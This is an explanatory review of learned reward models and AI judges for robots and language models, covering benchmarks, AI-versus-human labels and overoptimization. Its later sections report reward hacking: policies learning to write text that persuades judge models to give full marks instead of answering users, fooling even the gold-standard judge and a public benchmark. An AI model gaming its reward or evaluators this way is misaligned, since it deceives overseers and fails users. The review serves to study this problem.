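| Collection | RoboReward 8B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD, picking and placing | 0.100 | 0.510 | 0.370 |
| KAIST, moving objects without grasping them | 0.396 | 0.868 | 1.491 |
| Berkeley RPT | 0.674 | 1.174 | 0.395 |
| Austin VIOLA, household tasks | 1.200 | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| Tokyo, two-armed robot | 1.394 | 1.366 | 1.789 |

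The best model overall had four times GPT-5's error on the Austin robot, making it one of the worst choices for that robot. A few dozen scored episodes from a particular robot would be a better guide to choosing its reward model than the overall ranking.

### Training a real robot arm

Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a WidowX robot arm on two new tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a yellow towel and pulling open a drawer. The arm started with a policy learned from demonstrations of other tasks. At the end of each episode, the reward came from a person, RoboReward 8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data, but not on the RoboReward data. After 6,000 training steps, the researchers tested each policy 20 times.

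| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

In 20 trials, 80% and 90% are 16 and 18 successes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even the larger gap on the monkey task, 10 successes against 15, is uncertain. RoboReward's lead over Gemini on that task, 10 successes against 2, is much harder to explain by chance. The study gives one success rate for each reward and task, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

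The comparison with the person isn't quite fair either, because the person gave 1 for success and 0 for anything else, while both models gave scores from 1 to 5. A person who also gave credit for partial progress might have trained the arm faster.

The two models' average errors on the benchmark differ by only about a quarter of a level, but the robot policies trained on their scores differed by 35 to 40 percentage points.

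### An object in mid-air and a drawer that opened

Lee and colleagues looked at individual mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. In one episode, the gripper slipped to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave a 5. In another, the robot opened the drawer, but the model gave it a 2. In a third, the arm was still holding the monkey above the towel when the video ended, but the model gave a 5, as if the robot had put the monkey down.

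They then asked the model to describe each video in detail. It correctly identified the objects, down to the label on a can of green beans, but was much less reliable about what happened. It described fingers closing around the handle in the first video and a toy being lowered onto the towel in the third, though neither was visible. Its description of the second video ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle. The model seems to fill in what usually happens in such a video, or to stop tracking events before the end, when the outcome is shown.

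The shut drawer and the hovering monkey are false positives, the more harmful kind of error in the matrix games.

### Accepting only confident successes

Requiring more certainty from the reward model is one way to reduce false positives. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a reward model to select training examples for a robot arm. Because real attempts are slow to collect, they also generated attempts with a video model, which predicted what the cameras would show after each action. A version of Qwen3-VL, trained on the outcomes of real attempts, judged whether each generated attempt had succeeded. The policy then learned to imitate the successes.

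The simplest method is to ask the reward model for a yes or a no. To check this method, the researchers labelled 40 attempts by hand. The model recognised 15 of the 22 successes but accepted 8 of the 18 failures, so about a third of the attempts it accepted had failed.

Guo and colleagues instead read the probability that the model assigned to "yes" and accepted an attempt only if it exceeded 0.8. An attempt scored at 0.6 would normally get a yes, but this rule counts it as a failure. They report a significant drop in false positives on the same 40 attempts. A stricter rule also tends to discard more real successes. That matters little when another attempt is easy to generate, but it would matter more if the robot had to repeat each attempt.

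After two rounds, the average success rate on five types of task, including scooping snacks and erasing a whiteboard, rose from 46.0% to 86.8%. Training on real successes alone raised it to 75.2%. The researchers did not train a policy without the threshold, so the threshold's contribution to the gain is unknown.

The threshold also relies on the probability rising with success, which isn't guaranteed. TOPReward uses an unmodified model's probability of "true" directly as the reward. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested it on real-robot videos and found that it gave its highest score to the most complete attempt at a task less often than random choice would have.

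### Better training objectives or better data?

Many visual reward models come with a new training objective, the formula that training minimises. They usually also use new data and a different base model, so any of these could explain a better result. Roy and colleagues compared objectives while keeping the data and base model the same. They trained SigLIP 2 on 132 successful demonstrations of simulated robot-arm tasks and tested it on three tasks left out of training.

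The simplest objective, the triplet loss, uses a written goal and two frames from the same demonstration. The later frame should be more similar to the goal than the earlier one, by at least a fixed margin:

penalty = max(0, similarity of earlier frame − similarity of later frame + margin)

With a margin of 0.1, an earlier frame with a similarity of 0.30 and a later one at 0.35 give a penalty of 0.05, which falls to zero if the later frame is at 0.40 or above. The other objectives are more elaborate. For example, R3M also compares frames with one another, and LIV sums three different penalties.

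| Training objective | Picks the moment with the higher true reward | Correlation of score with time in expert episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None (original SigLIP 2) | 46.9% | −0.18 |
| LIV | 52.1% | 0.34 |
| VIP, text version | 58.1% | 0.32 |
| R3M | 66.4% | 0.61 |
| Triplet loss | 68.9% | 0.63 |

The triplet loss does only slightly better than R3M but clearly better than LIV and VIP, so the more complicated formulas brought no benefit here. No objective produced scores that rose reliably during an expert's episode of opening a door, which requires reaching the handle and then pulling.

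Roy and colleagues suggest that much of the progress claimed for new objectives may come from data and model design. They infer this by elimination, since they varied neither. They also trained no agents on the resulting rewards. The experiment used only 132 demonstrations, so it can't show whether a complicated objective would help on a large data set.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) varied both the training objective and the data, starting from Qwen3-VL 4B and a collection of more than a million episodes. It used a version of Kendall's correlation to measure how well the model's final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. When the model learned only to predict progress from successful episodes, the correlation on new scenes was 0.31. When it also learned to judge which of two videos was better, the correlation rose to 0.54, and adding failed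 episodes raised it to 0.64. In a smaller test in simulation, the same two steps raised it from 0.63 to 0.74 and then to 0.92, so the failed episodes helped more than the new objective there.

The base model mattered even more. When the researchers replaced Qwen3-VL with a network designed for smaller data sets, the correlation fell to 0.01.

The choice of objective can therefore make a large difference, partly because it determines which data a model can use. Nobody knows what progress score to give each frame of a failed attempt, so most of the failed episodes would have been unusable without comparisons.

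### Newer reward models, people and simulators

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also used Robometer to train a real robot arm, starting from a policy that succeeded in 20% of attempts. Within 45 minutes, success on a one-stage task reached 85%, compared with 55% when RoboReward 4B supplied the reward. On a two-stage task, success was 70% with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The system treated that score as success and ended the episode, so the arm learned to repeat the mistake.

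The real-robot comparison did not include human rewards, so it doesn't show how much of the gap that Lee and colleagues measured has closed. In simulation, agents on two tasks learned two to four times faster with a version of Robometer than with a reward given only for success, though the agents rewarded only for success eventually reached nearly 100% success too.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, checked three reward models more directly, by comparing them with people's rankings of robot attempts in RoboArena. One was GPT-5 using GVL, a method in which a model estimates progress from individual frames. For picking up and placing objects, the models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs as people did. For tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard, the figure was 52% to 62%, and guessing would give 50%.

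The models tended to reward visible progress and overlook how the robot achieved it. In one video, two robot hands had to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high scores. In another, a robot spilled some nuts while pouring them onto a plate, but two of the models kept raising their scores. Tian and colleagues attribute this tendency to a shortage of real failures in training data. When they included videos of real failures in GVL's prompt, its rankings agreed better with people's.

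By November 2026, general-purpose models had overtaken the specialised ones at judging finished attempts. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 reward models and ways of prompting them on 1,117 videos of real robots. People had marked when the robot completed each part of a task and when it undid one, for example by dropping an object. The table shows the Kendall correlation between final scores and actual completion, followed by two measures of how well the models detected setbacks.

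| Model | Ranking of finished attempts | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.695 | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.646 | 24% | 70% |
| Flora-Rewarder 27B | 0.572 | 47% | 17% |
| Robometer 4B | 0.473 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.314 | 4% | 21% |

The best models are thus fairly good at rewarding an episode once, at its end, but none is reliable enough to reward every step. GPT-6.1 Sol missed three in four setbacks. Flora-Rewarder caught nearly half, but most of the setbacks it flagged were not real. RoboReward was built to score finished episodes, and its five levels are too coarse to register most changes during one.

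Setbacks that look like progress were especially hard to detect. General-purpose models often detected when a robot dropped something, but rarely when it placed an object neatly in the wrong location. Recognizing that error requires comparing the object's destination with the instruction. In one video, a robot putting books back knocked over the shelf, and two of nine models gave a higher score at the end than before the fall.

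No model had an output for cases where the camera's view left out what mattered. Extra cameras helped models designed to take several views at once.

This weakness also affects a common test of reward models, shown in the last column of the table for Roy and colleagues. The test checks whether scores rise during successful episodes. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that a score equal to the number of seconds elapsed would pass it perfectly.

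*CriticHack* (2026) examines what a robot learns when it trains on such scores. In one simulated task, the robot must open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. In another, it must put a red cube on a block while a similar cube stands nearby. Robometer computes the reward from eight frames of each attempt. The simulator records which drawer or cube the robot actually moved, and this record is also used to reward a comparison policy with the same starting point and amount of training. Liang, Lin and colleagues report that training on a learned reward can raise both the success rate and the rate of wrong-object failures. Both can rise at once because fewer attempts end with the robot achieving nothing.

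## Training language models on AI labels instead of human labels

When the agent is a language model, its behaviour is text, so a judge model can read all of it, whereas a robot's reward model has to infer from video what the robot did. The state is the user's prompt plus whatever the agent has written so far, and each action adds a word or part of a word. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the answer, from a reward model trained on human comparisons of answers. These comparisons are expensive, so researchers have tried getting them from a language model instead.

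In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) were the first to train a language model on AI labels instead of human labels. They wrote a short list of principles and used it to train a harmless chatbot without human labels for harm. They did this partly for speed, because developers who use human labels have to collect new ones whenever they change the objective. But they combined AI labels for harm with human labels for helpfulness, and did not test AI labels against human labels.

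### From a judge's opinion to a reward

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran that test, and tried two ways of using a language model's opinion.

In the first, the language model replaces the human labellers. It reads a prompt and two answers, writes out its reasoning, and then replies "1" or "2". The researchers record the probability of each reply, which measures the model's confidence. Like Tu and colleagues, they ask twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, but they average the two results. If the model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the label for A is 0.75. They then train a small reward model on these labels, and it supplies the reward during reinforcement learning, much as in Motif.

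The second way does without the reward model. The judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 while the agent trains. If P(1) is the probability that the judge gives a 1, and so on, then

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge model gives 7 and 8 a probability of 50% each, its score is 7.5, which a program then rescales to a range of −1 to 1. This resembles the graded reward that Kwon and colleagues suggested for their yes-or-no verdicts.

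Direct scoring requires calling the judge for every answer the agent writes, but it does not rely on a reward model that becomes outdated as the agent's writing changes.

### Human labels against AI labels

The agent was the smallest version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, and the largest version supplied the AI labels. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. For each task, one reward model learned from human labels and another from AI labels on the same pairs of answers. The summary task had 92,000 pairs, and each conversation task had more than 40,000.

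Human raters then ranked the trained agents' answers by overall quality, without ties.

| How often raters preferred the first to the second | Summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on AI labels, starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Agent trained on human labels, starting model | 73% | 64% |
| Agent trained on AI labels, agent trained on human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between the results with human labels and with AI labels is statistically significant. On the third task, raters marked each reply as harmless or harmful. They found 64% of the starting model's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 88% for the model trained on AI labels. This measure does not account for usefulness, so a model that refused every request could score 100%.

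Length explains part of the improvement on summaries. Both trained agents wrote summaries over 20% longer than the starting model's, and people tend to prefer longer summaries. After a statistical correction for length, the win rate over the starting model fell to 59% for the agent trained on AI labels and 61% for the agent trained on human labels. The two agents were still close, with raters preferring the AI-label agent to the human-label agent 47% of the time.

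An overall ranking also doesn't show how the agents' faults differ. The researchers noticed that the human-label agent sometimes invented details, such as the age of a post's author, and that the AI-label agent sometimes wrote run-on sentences. When raters scored 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, they found no significant difference, but a sample that small could reveal only a large one. AI judgement also played some part in the human-label agent's results, because a language model helped choose which saved version of each agent to show the raters.

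The two reward models differed more than the agents trained with them. This table shows how often each reward model agreed with held-out human labels.

| Reward model trained on | Summaries | Helpful replies | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| AI labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |

The human-label reward model was more accurate on every task, yet the agent trained with it was no better on two of them and worse on the third. Lee, Phatale and colleagues found something similar when they changed the prompt used to generate AI labels for summaries. A simple prompt led to a reward model with 77.9% accuracy and a detailed one to 74.2%, but raters preferred the agent from the detailed prompt 59% of the time. The detailed prompt's labels had agreed slightly more with people's, at 78.0% against 76.1%. The preferred agent therefore came from more accurate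 labels but a less accurate reward model, though this is only one pair of agents.

### Scoring without a reward model

For the direct method, the researchers used the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge to save computation. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. They also preferred them 60% of the time (56% after the correction for length) to summaries from an agent whose reward model was trained on the same small model's labels. On helpful replies, the direct method beat the starting model 66% of the time, even though the same network served as both judge and starting model. The study did not compare the direct method with human labels head to head.

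Lee, Phatale and colleagues attribute the advantage to asking the judge directly and to avoiding an outdated reward model. Rating one answer at a time may also help, because it removes any bias from the order of the answers. When the researchers swapped two summaries, the smallest PaLM 2 chose the same position again in 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for the largest.

### Prompted judges and reward models on a benchmark

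All of these models are now old. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent comparison that uses 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. A smaller set has several equally good answers. The prompts test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and obeying precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The table shows the percentage scores of three prompted models and two trained reward models.

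| Model | Overall | Facts | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | On topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (trained) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (prompted) | 77.7 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 84.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (prompted) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 |
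| Malik and colleagues' own 70B (trained) | 76.1 | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 |

A trained reward model with only 8 billion parameters came first overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro was well ahead in mathematics, where a judge can work out the answer before choosing. The prompted models date from the first half of 2025, so the table is a poor guide to the best judges at the end of 2026.

### Benchmark rank and training

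The benchmark predicts well how a reward model performs in one use, picking the best of several answers. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each question and had a reward model pick the best. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

Reinforcement learning gave different results. They used each of 17 trained reward models to train the same agent. Very weak reward models produced weak agents, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. The exceptions were reward models built on a different base model from the agent's or trained on a different kind of prompt. These often didn't improve the agent at all, even though some were among the highest scorers.

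In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues (2026) included prompted judges in such a test. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers a simple program can't check. The reward came from either a trained reward model or a judge that reasoned in writing before scoring, and neither saw the correct answer. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's average score on five mathematics competitions.

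| Source of the reward | Type | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 35.2% |
| Athene 8B | trained reward model | 29.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | trained reward model | 36.0% |
| AceMath 7B | trained reward model | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | prompted judge | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | prompted judge | 38.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | prompted judge | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | prompted judge | 41.9% |
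| Qwen3-32B, retrained | trained judge | 43.4% |

The top scorer on RewardBench 2 barely improved the agent when used as the reward, and an unmodified copy of the agent's starting model worked better. The judges had the advantage of using more computation, because they wrote out their reasoning. The study reports one result per reward, so a gap of a point or two could be chance, but the gap between 36% and 42% is less likely to be.

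On open-ended chat, the prompted judge's lead was smaller and less consistent. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained with its own judgments as the reward, it won 43.9% of comparisons on one test, against 43.0% with Skywork's reward model. In creative writing it won 14.7%, against 8.4% with Skywork and 15.8% with Athene. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 graded these tests, and they may favor some of the same kinds of answers as a language-model judge.

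The judge in the last row of the mathematics table was trained on labels from an AI instead of humans. gpt-oss-120b marked 18,774 of the starting model's answers as right or wrong, and the judge, Qwen3-32B, learned to predict those marks. Its accuracy on new answers rose from 70% to 81%. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained the judge on a different model's answers, it got better at judging that model's answers, but the agent trained with it did not benefit. Malik and colleagues' mismatched reward models failed in a similar way. A reward has to be accurate on the answers of the agent it trains, and a benchmark built from other models' answers can't measure that.

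*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger judge, GPT-5, to train agents on mathematics, code, translation and chat at once. GPT-5 also graded the translation and chat tests, so the mathematics and code results are the fairer comparison.

| Agent and test | Before training | Skywork reward model | GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, school maths | 32.0% | 0.0% | 92.0% |
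| Qwen3-8B, competition maths | 19.8% | 35.8% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, coding problems | 6.3% | 7.6% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 60.5% | 11.3% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, competition maths | 49.8% | 47.6% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding problems | 11.2% | 9.0% | 7.2% |

GPT-5 was clearly better than Skywork for Qwen but worse on two of the three tests for Llama. Qwen probably scored zero because it stopped writing answers in the format the test required, not because it got worse at arithmetic, since its score on harder problems rose. The training was also erratic. A hand-written reward that used the test's own rule for correct answers lowered Llama's score on school maths from 60.5% to 42.4%.

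A judge can also pick the right answer for a bad reason, which accuracy doesn't measure. *R-Align* (2026) reports that the accuracy of judges that explain their verdicts only weakly predicted how well agents performed after training on those verdicts. A score that also included the quality of the reasons predicted this much better, with a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark.

### One rule or fifty-seven

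Judge models are also now given more complicated instructions, such as a rubric or a company's rules for its chatbot, which can run to dozens of items. Lambert describes how AI feedback spread from labelling pairs of answers to scoring answers against written rubrics, which lets reinforcement learning be used on tasks with no checkable answer.

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found that judge models apply a rule less strictly when it is part of a long list. The Princeton group took 57 rules from a simplified version of OpenAI's published rules for its models. Six judge models checked 500 conversations against each rule alone and against the whole list. Depending on the judge, verdicts changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, almost always becoming more lenient.

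In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot says it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule on regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violations when given the full list of rules.

Many of the largest shifts were on style rules, such as being concise or warm, where a second rule may reasonably soften the first. But judges also became more lenient on rules meant to be absolute, including one about staying within an agreed scope of action. If the verdict is used as a reward, a missed violation is a false positive, and the model is rewarded for breaking the rule.

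To measure the effect on whole verdicts, Liao and colleagues count a "yes" (a violation) as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0. Breaking any rule breaks the list, so a consistent judge satisfies

verdict on the list = highest verdict on any single rule

With two rules, judges broke this equation in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations, and with all 57 they broke it in 40% to 80%. Some of this increase may come from mistakes in the single-rule checks. If each check wrongly reported a violation 2% of the time, independently of the others, then 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm for about 68% of answers that broke no rule (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). The study has no human verdicts to show which reading of a rule is correct.

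Prompting judges to give a separate verdict on every rule before the overall one made three of them more consistent and two less so. Retraining worked better. The researchers rewarded Google's Gemma 4 31B when its verdict on the full list matched the combination of its earlier single-rule verdicts. On new conversations, its inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Retraining changed 36.4% of the judge's verdicts on the full list but only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules, and it made the judge's reasoning longer.

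Retraining therefore made Gemma agree more often with its own stricter readings, which is an improvement only where those readings are right. Liao and colleagues say that training towards the more lenient verdicts would be equally valid. They also tried having a program rewrite the rules, without retraining the judge. The program added explicit priorities and exceptions. With the better of two rewritten lists, 21.4% of conversations went from inconsistent to consistent, and 4.0% went the other way. They did not train any agents on the judges' verdicts, so the effect on agents' behaviour is unknown.

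### Choosing between a prompt and labels

A reward model trained on human comparisons is a reasonable default for ordinary chat when tens of thousands of those comparisons already exist. Adding AI labels may not help, since Lee, Phatale and colleagues found no improvement when they combined the two kinds for summaries. Prompting a language model is the better choice when there are only a handful of labels, as it was in Kwon and colleagues' negotiations. A few hundred human labels can be used to check or correct an AI judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes work on combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues still recommend trained human experts as the standard for medicine, law and employment.

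A prompt suits a changing objective better than a reward model does, because developers can edit a sentence and start the next training run the same day, whereas a reward model needs new labels. AI labels make relabelling cheaper. Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated that a label cost $0.06 from GPT-4 and $0.67 from a person, at 2023 prices and excluding the cost of training the labellers. At those rates, relabelling all 92,000 pairs of summaries would cost about $5,500 with GPT-4 and $62,000 with people.

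Labels, however, only have to be produced once, while a judge has to be called for every score. The longest runs by Whitehouse and colleagues had 1,000 steps, each with 32 prompts and 8 answers per prompt, or 256,000 answers in total. Comparing each answer with the other seven, in both orders, takes 56 calls per prompt, instead of 8 to score each answer on its own. Checking every answer against 57 rules separately would take 14.6 million calls. A small reward model can easily score this many answers and can be used again in the next run.

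Feng and colleagues had GPT-5 choose a suitable small reward model for each kind of task or write a program to check the answers, instead of scoring every answer itself. This used about 80% fewer tokens than GPT-5 as a judge, and Llama's average score over all tests was slightly higher, at 41.7 against 39.9.

The kind of error a labeller makes can matter more than the number of errors. Suppose that people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and that a labeller reverses 22% of its labels at random. Its labels then favour A in 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 72% of cases. A reward model trained on enough of these labels learns too small a gap between A and B but still ranks them correctly. This may be one reason why agents trained on AI labels were as good as those trained on human labels, even though the AI labels were less accurate.

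Collecting more AI labels doesn't correct systematic errors in them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists two such errors: AI judges prefer answers in a certain position, and they prefer their own writing. Asking the judge to compare the answers in both orders cancels the position preference, but there is no equally simple way to remove the preference for its own writing. An agent that trains long enough against a judge with this preference can learn to satisfy it instead of the user.

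## What happens when training pushes hard against a judge model

Researchers can watch an agent learn to exploit a judge's faults only if they have a second, better score that the agent never trains on.

### A strong model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the pattern for such experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to know how far training could raise a policy's score from a reward model before its answers stopped getting better. Human raters would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then trained a version of GPT-3 on each proxy's score and tracked the gold score as well.

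Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization and connect it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They plotted the gold score against the policy's distance from the starting model. The distance comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how much more probable the policy's answers have become than they were under the starting model. If d is the square root of the KL, then

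gold score after reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)

gold score after choosing the best of n answers = d(α − βd)

A larger α makes the initial rise faster, and a larger β makes the fall earlier and steeper. The second formula describes a simpler method, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The KL for this method is log n − (n − 1)/n.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Choosing the best of 148 answers gives a KL of 4, so d is 2 and the gold score is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, its highest possible value. Choosing the best of 22,000 gives a d of 3 and a gold score of 3 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.75. The proxy scores the answer from the larger search higher, but that answer is worse. Gao and colleagues worked out this formula from searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they extended the search to 60,000. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), which used a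 70-billion-parameter gold model and newer proxies, fits a different curve, so the exact formula is not settled.

One cause of the decline is that the proxy becomes outdated as the policy's answers change, as Pan and colleagues also note. Larger proxies and more comparisons helped in the 2022 experiments. Subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a common precaution, did not help. At any distance from that model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

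### Judges that answer at once

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues applied the same design to judge models, with gpt-oss-120b as the gold-standard judge. They trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 scored answers. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. They then trained three policies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps, or about five days.

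Judges that answered immediately led to severe reward hacking at every size. Most of the policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on, while their gold scores from gpt-oss-120b peaked and then dropped. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the drop but did not prevent it. With the 14B judge, the researchers also tried penalizing the policy for moving away from the starting model, but the gold score fell at all four penalty strengths they tested.

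### Judges that reason first

The gold score kept rising for policies trained on the 4B and 8B judges that reasoned before answering, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained on a 1.7B reasoning judge still declined, though less severely than those trained on a 1.7B judge that answered at once. Going by the scores alone, reasoning seemed to have prevented reward hacking with the two larger judges.

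The researchers then inspected about 100 of the Llama policy's outputs and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. It had learned to write text that persuaded a judge to give full marks, and it did so consistently in these outputs. The judge's instructions already included a warning about answers crafted to get a high score, and more specific warnings did not help gpt-oss-120b detect such answers.

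The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed competitor. The Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 86.2% on the benchmark's difficult questions, where GPT-4.1's own answers scored 60.6%. The policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower, so the trick may depend on the starting model.

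### Why agreement did not predict the outcome

Liu and colleagues also measured how well each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 test answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' results by the gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, answers at once | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, answers at once, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
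| 4B, reasons first | 85.94 | High scores |
| 8B, reasons first | 89.34 | High scores |
| 4B, reasons first, no reasoning to copy | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasons first, no reasoning to copy | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.88 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 85.99 | Better than short reasoning, worse than long |

The 14B judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b more closely than the 4B reasoning judge did (87.82 versus 85.94). Yet of the two, only the 4B judge produced policies that passed when measured by the gold score.

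The other rows show the researchers' attempts to find out why. The successful judges were trained first to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning (distillation) and then to predict its scores. When the researchers skipped distillation, the 4B judge's agreement fell by less than a point, but policies trained against it no longer scored well with gpt-oss-120b.

The researchers next tried another way of giving the 14B judge some of gpt-oss-120b's thinking. They had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each prompt, listing what to look for in an answer. With these rubrics, the 14B judge had the highest agreement in the table, but the rubrics did not prevent reward hacking.

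Policies also earned higher gold scores when their judges had been trained to reason at greater length. The judges trained on gpt-oss-120b's short, medium and long reasoning wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens per answer. When the judge was an untrained Qwen3 4B that reasoned before judging, the policies' gold scores improved only slightly.

### When the gold-standard judge is fooled too

The gap between a proxy's score and a gold score shows only the errors that the two don't share. If a policy learns a trick that wrongly raises both scores, the experiment looks like a success. In this study, the policies with high gold scores may have been no more useful to a person than the ones that failed.

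A small judge that has learned to reason like the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, may well make the same mistakes, so an agent that learns to fool the small judge also learns to fool the large one. A judge trained only on scores has more weaknesses of its own, and tricks that exploit those don't work on gpt-oss-120b. This would explain why distillation mattered so much, although Liu and colleagues did not test it. They suggest instead that detailed guidance on how to judge is more valuable than scores alone.

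GPT-4.1 is not a fully independent check, because OpenAI made both it and gpt-oss-120b. A judge from another company might have caught the trick. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of three leading models from different families for this reason. But the simplest check in Liu and colleagues' study was also the most effective, because the problem was obvious to people who read the outputs.

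### Judging answers that a program can check

In school mathematics, a program can compare the final number with the correct one, so no gold-standard judge is needed. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), DeepSeek avoided learned reward models when it trained its R1 model to reason, because of reward hacking and cost. Math problems with checkable answers also make it possible to compare a judge with the true reward.

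In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on word problems. A judge model received each problem and proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and was asked whether the solution was right. The probability it gave to "Yes" determined the reward. Wang trained two more policies on the true reward, which was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows results on 200 new problems after 150 training steps. The "accepted" columns show the share of answers the judge accepted before and after training.

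| Source of the reward | 0.5B policy, correct | 0.5B policy, accepted | 1.5B policy, correct | 1.5B policy, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33% | – | 61% | – |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9% | 68% → 100% | 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 25% | 57% → 91% | 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% | 47% → 58% | 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11% | 60% → 91% | 44% | 65% → 93% |
| True reward | 32% | – | 65% | – |

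The judges accepted more and more answers, but the policies did not get better at mathematics. Wang tested 12 pairings of judge and policy, and none raised average accuracy by more than 4 percentage points at any point in training. Wang's policies mostly stayed level or got worse, whereas Gao and colleagues' policies improved before they declined.

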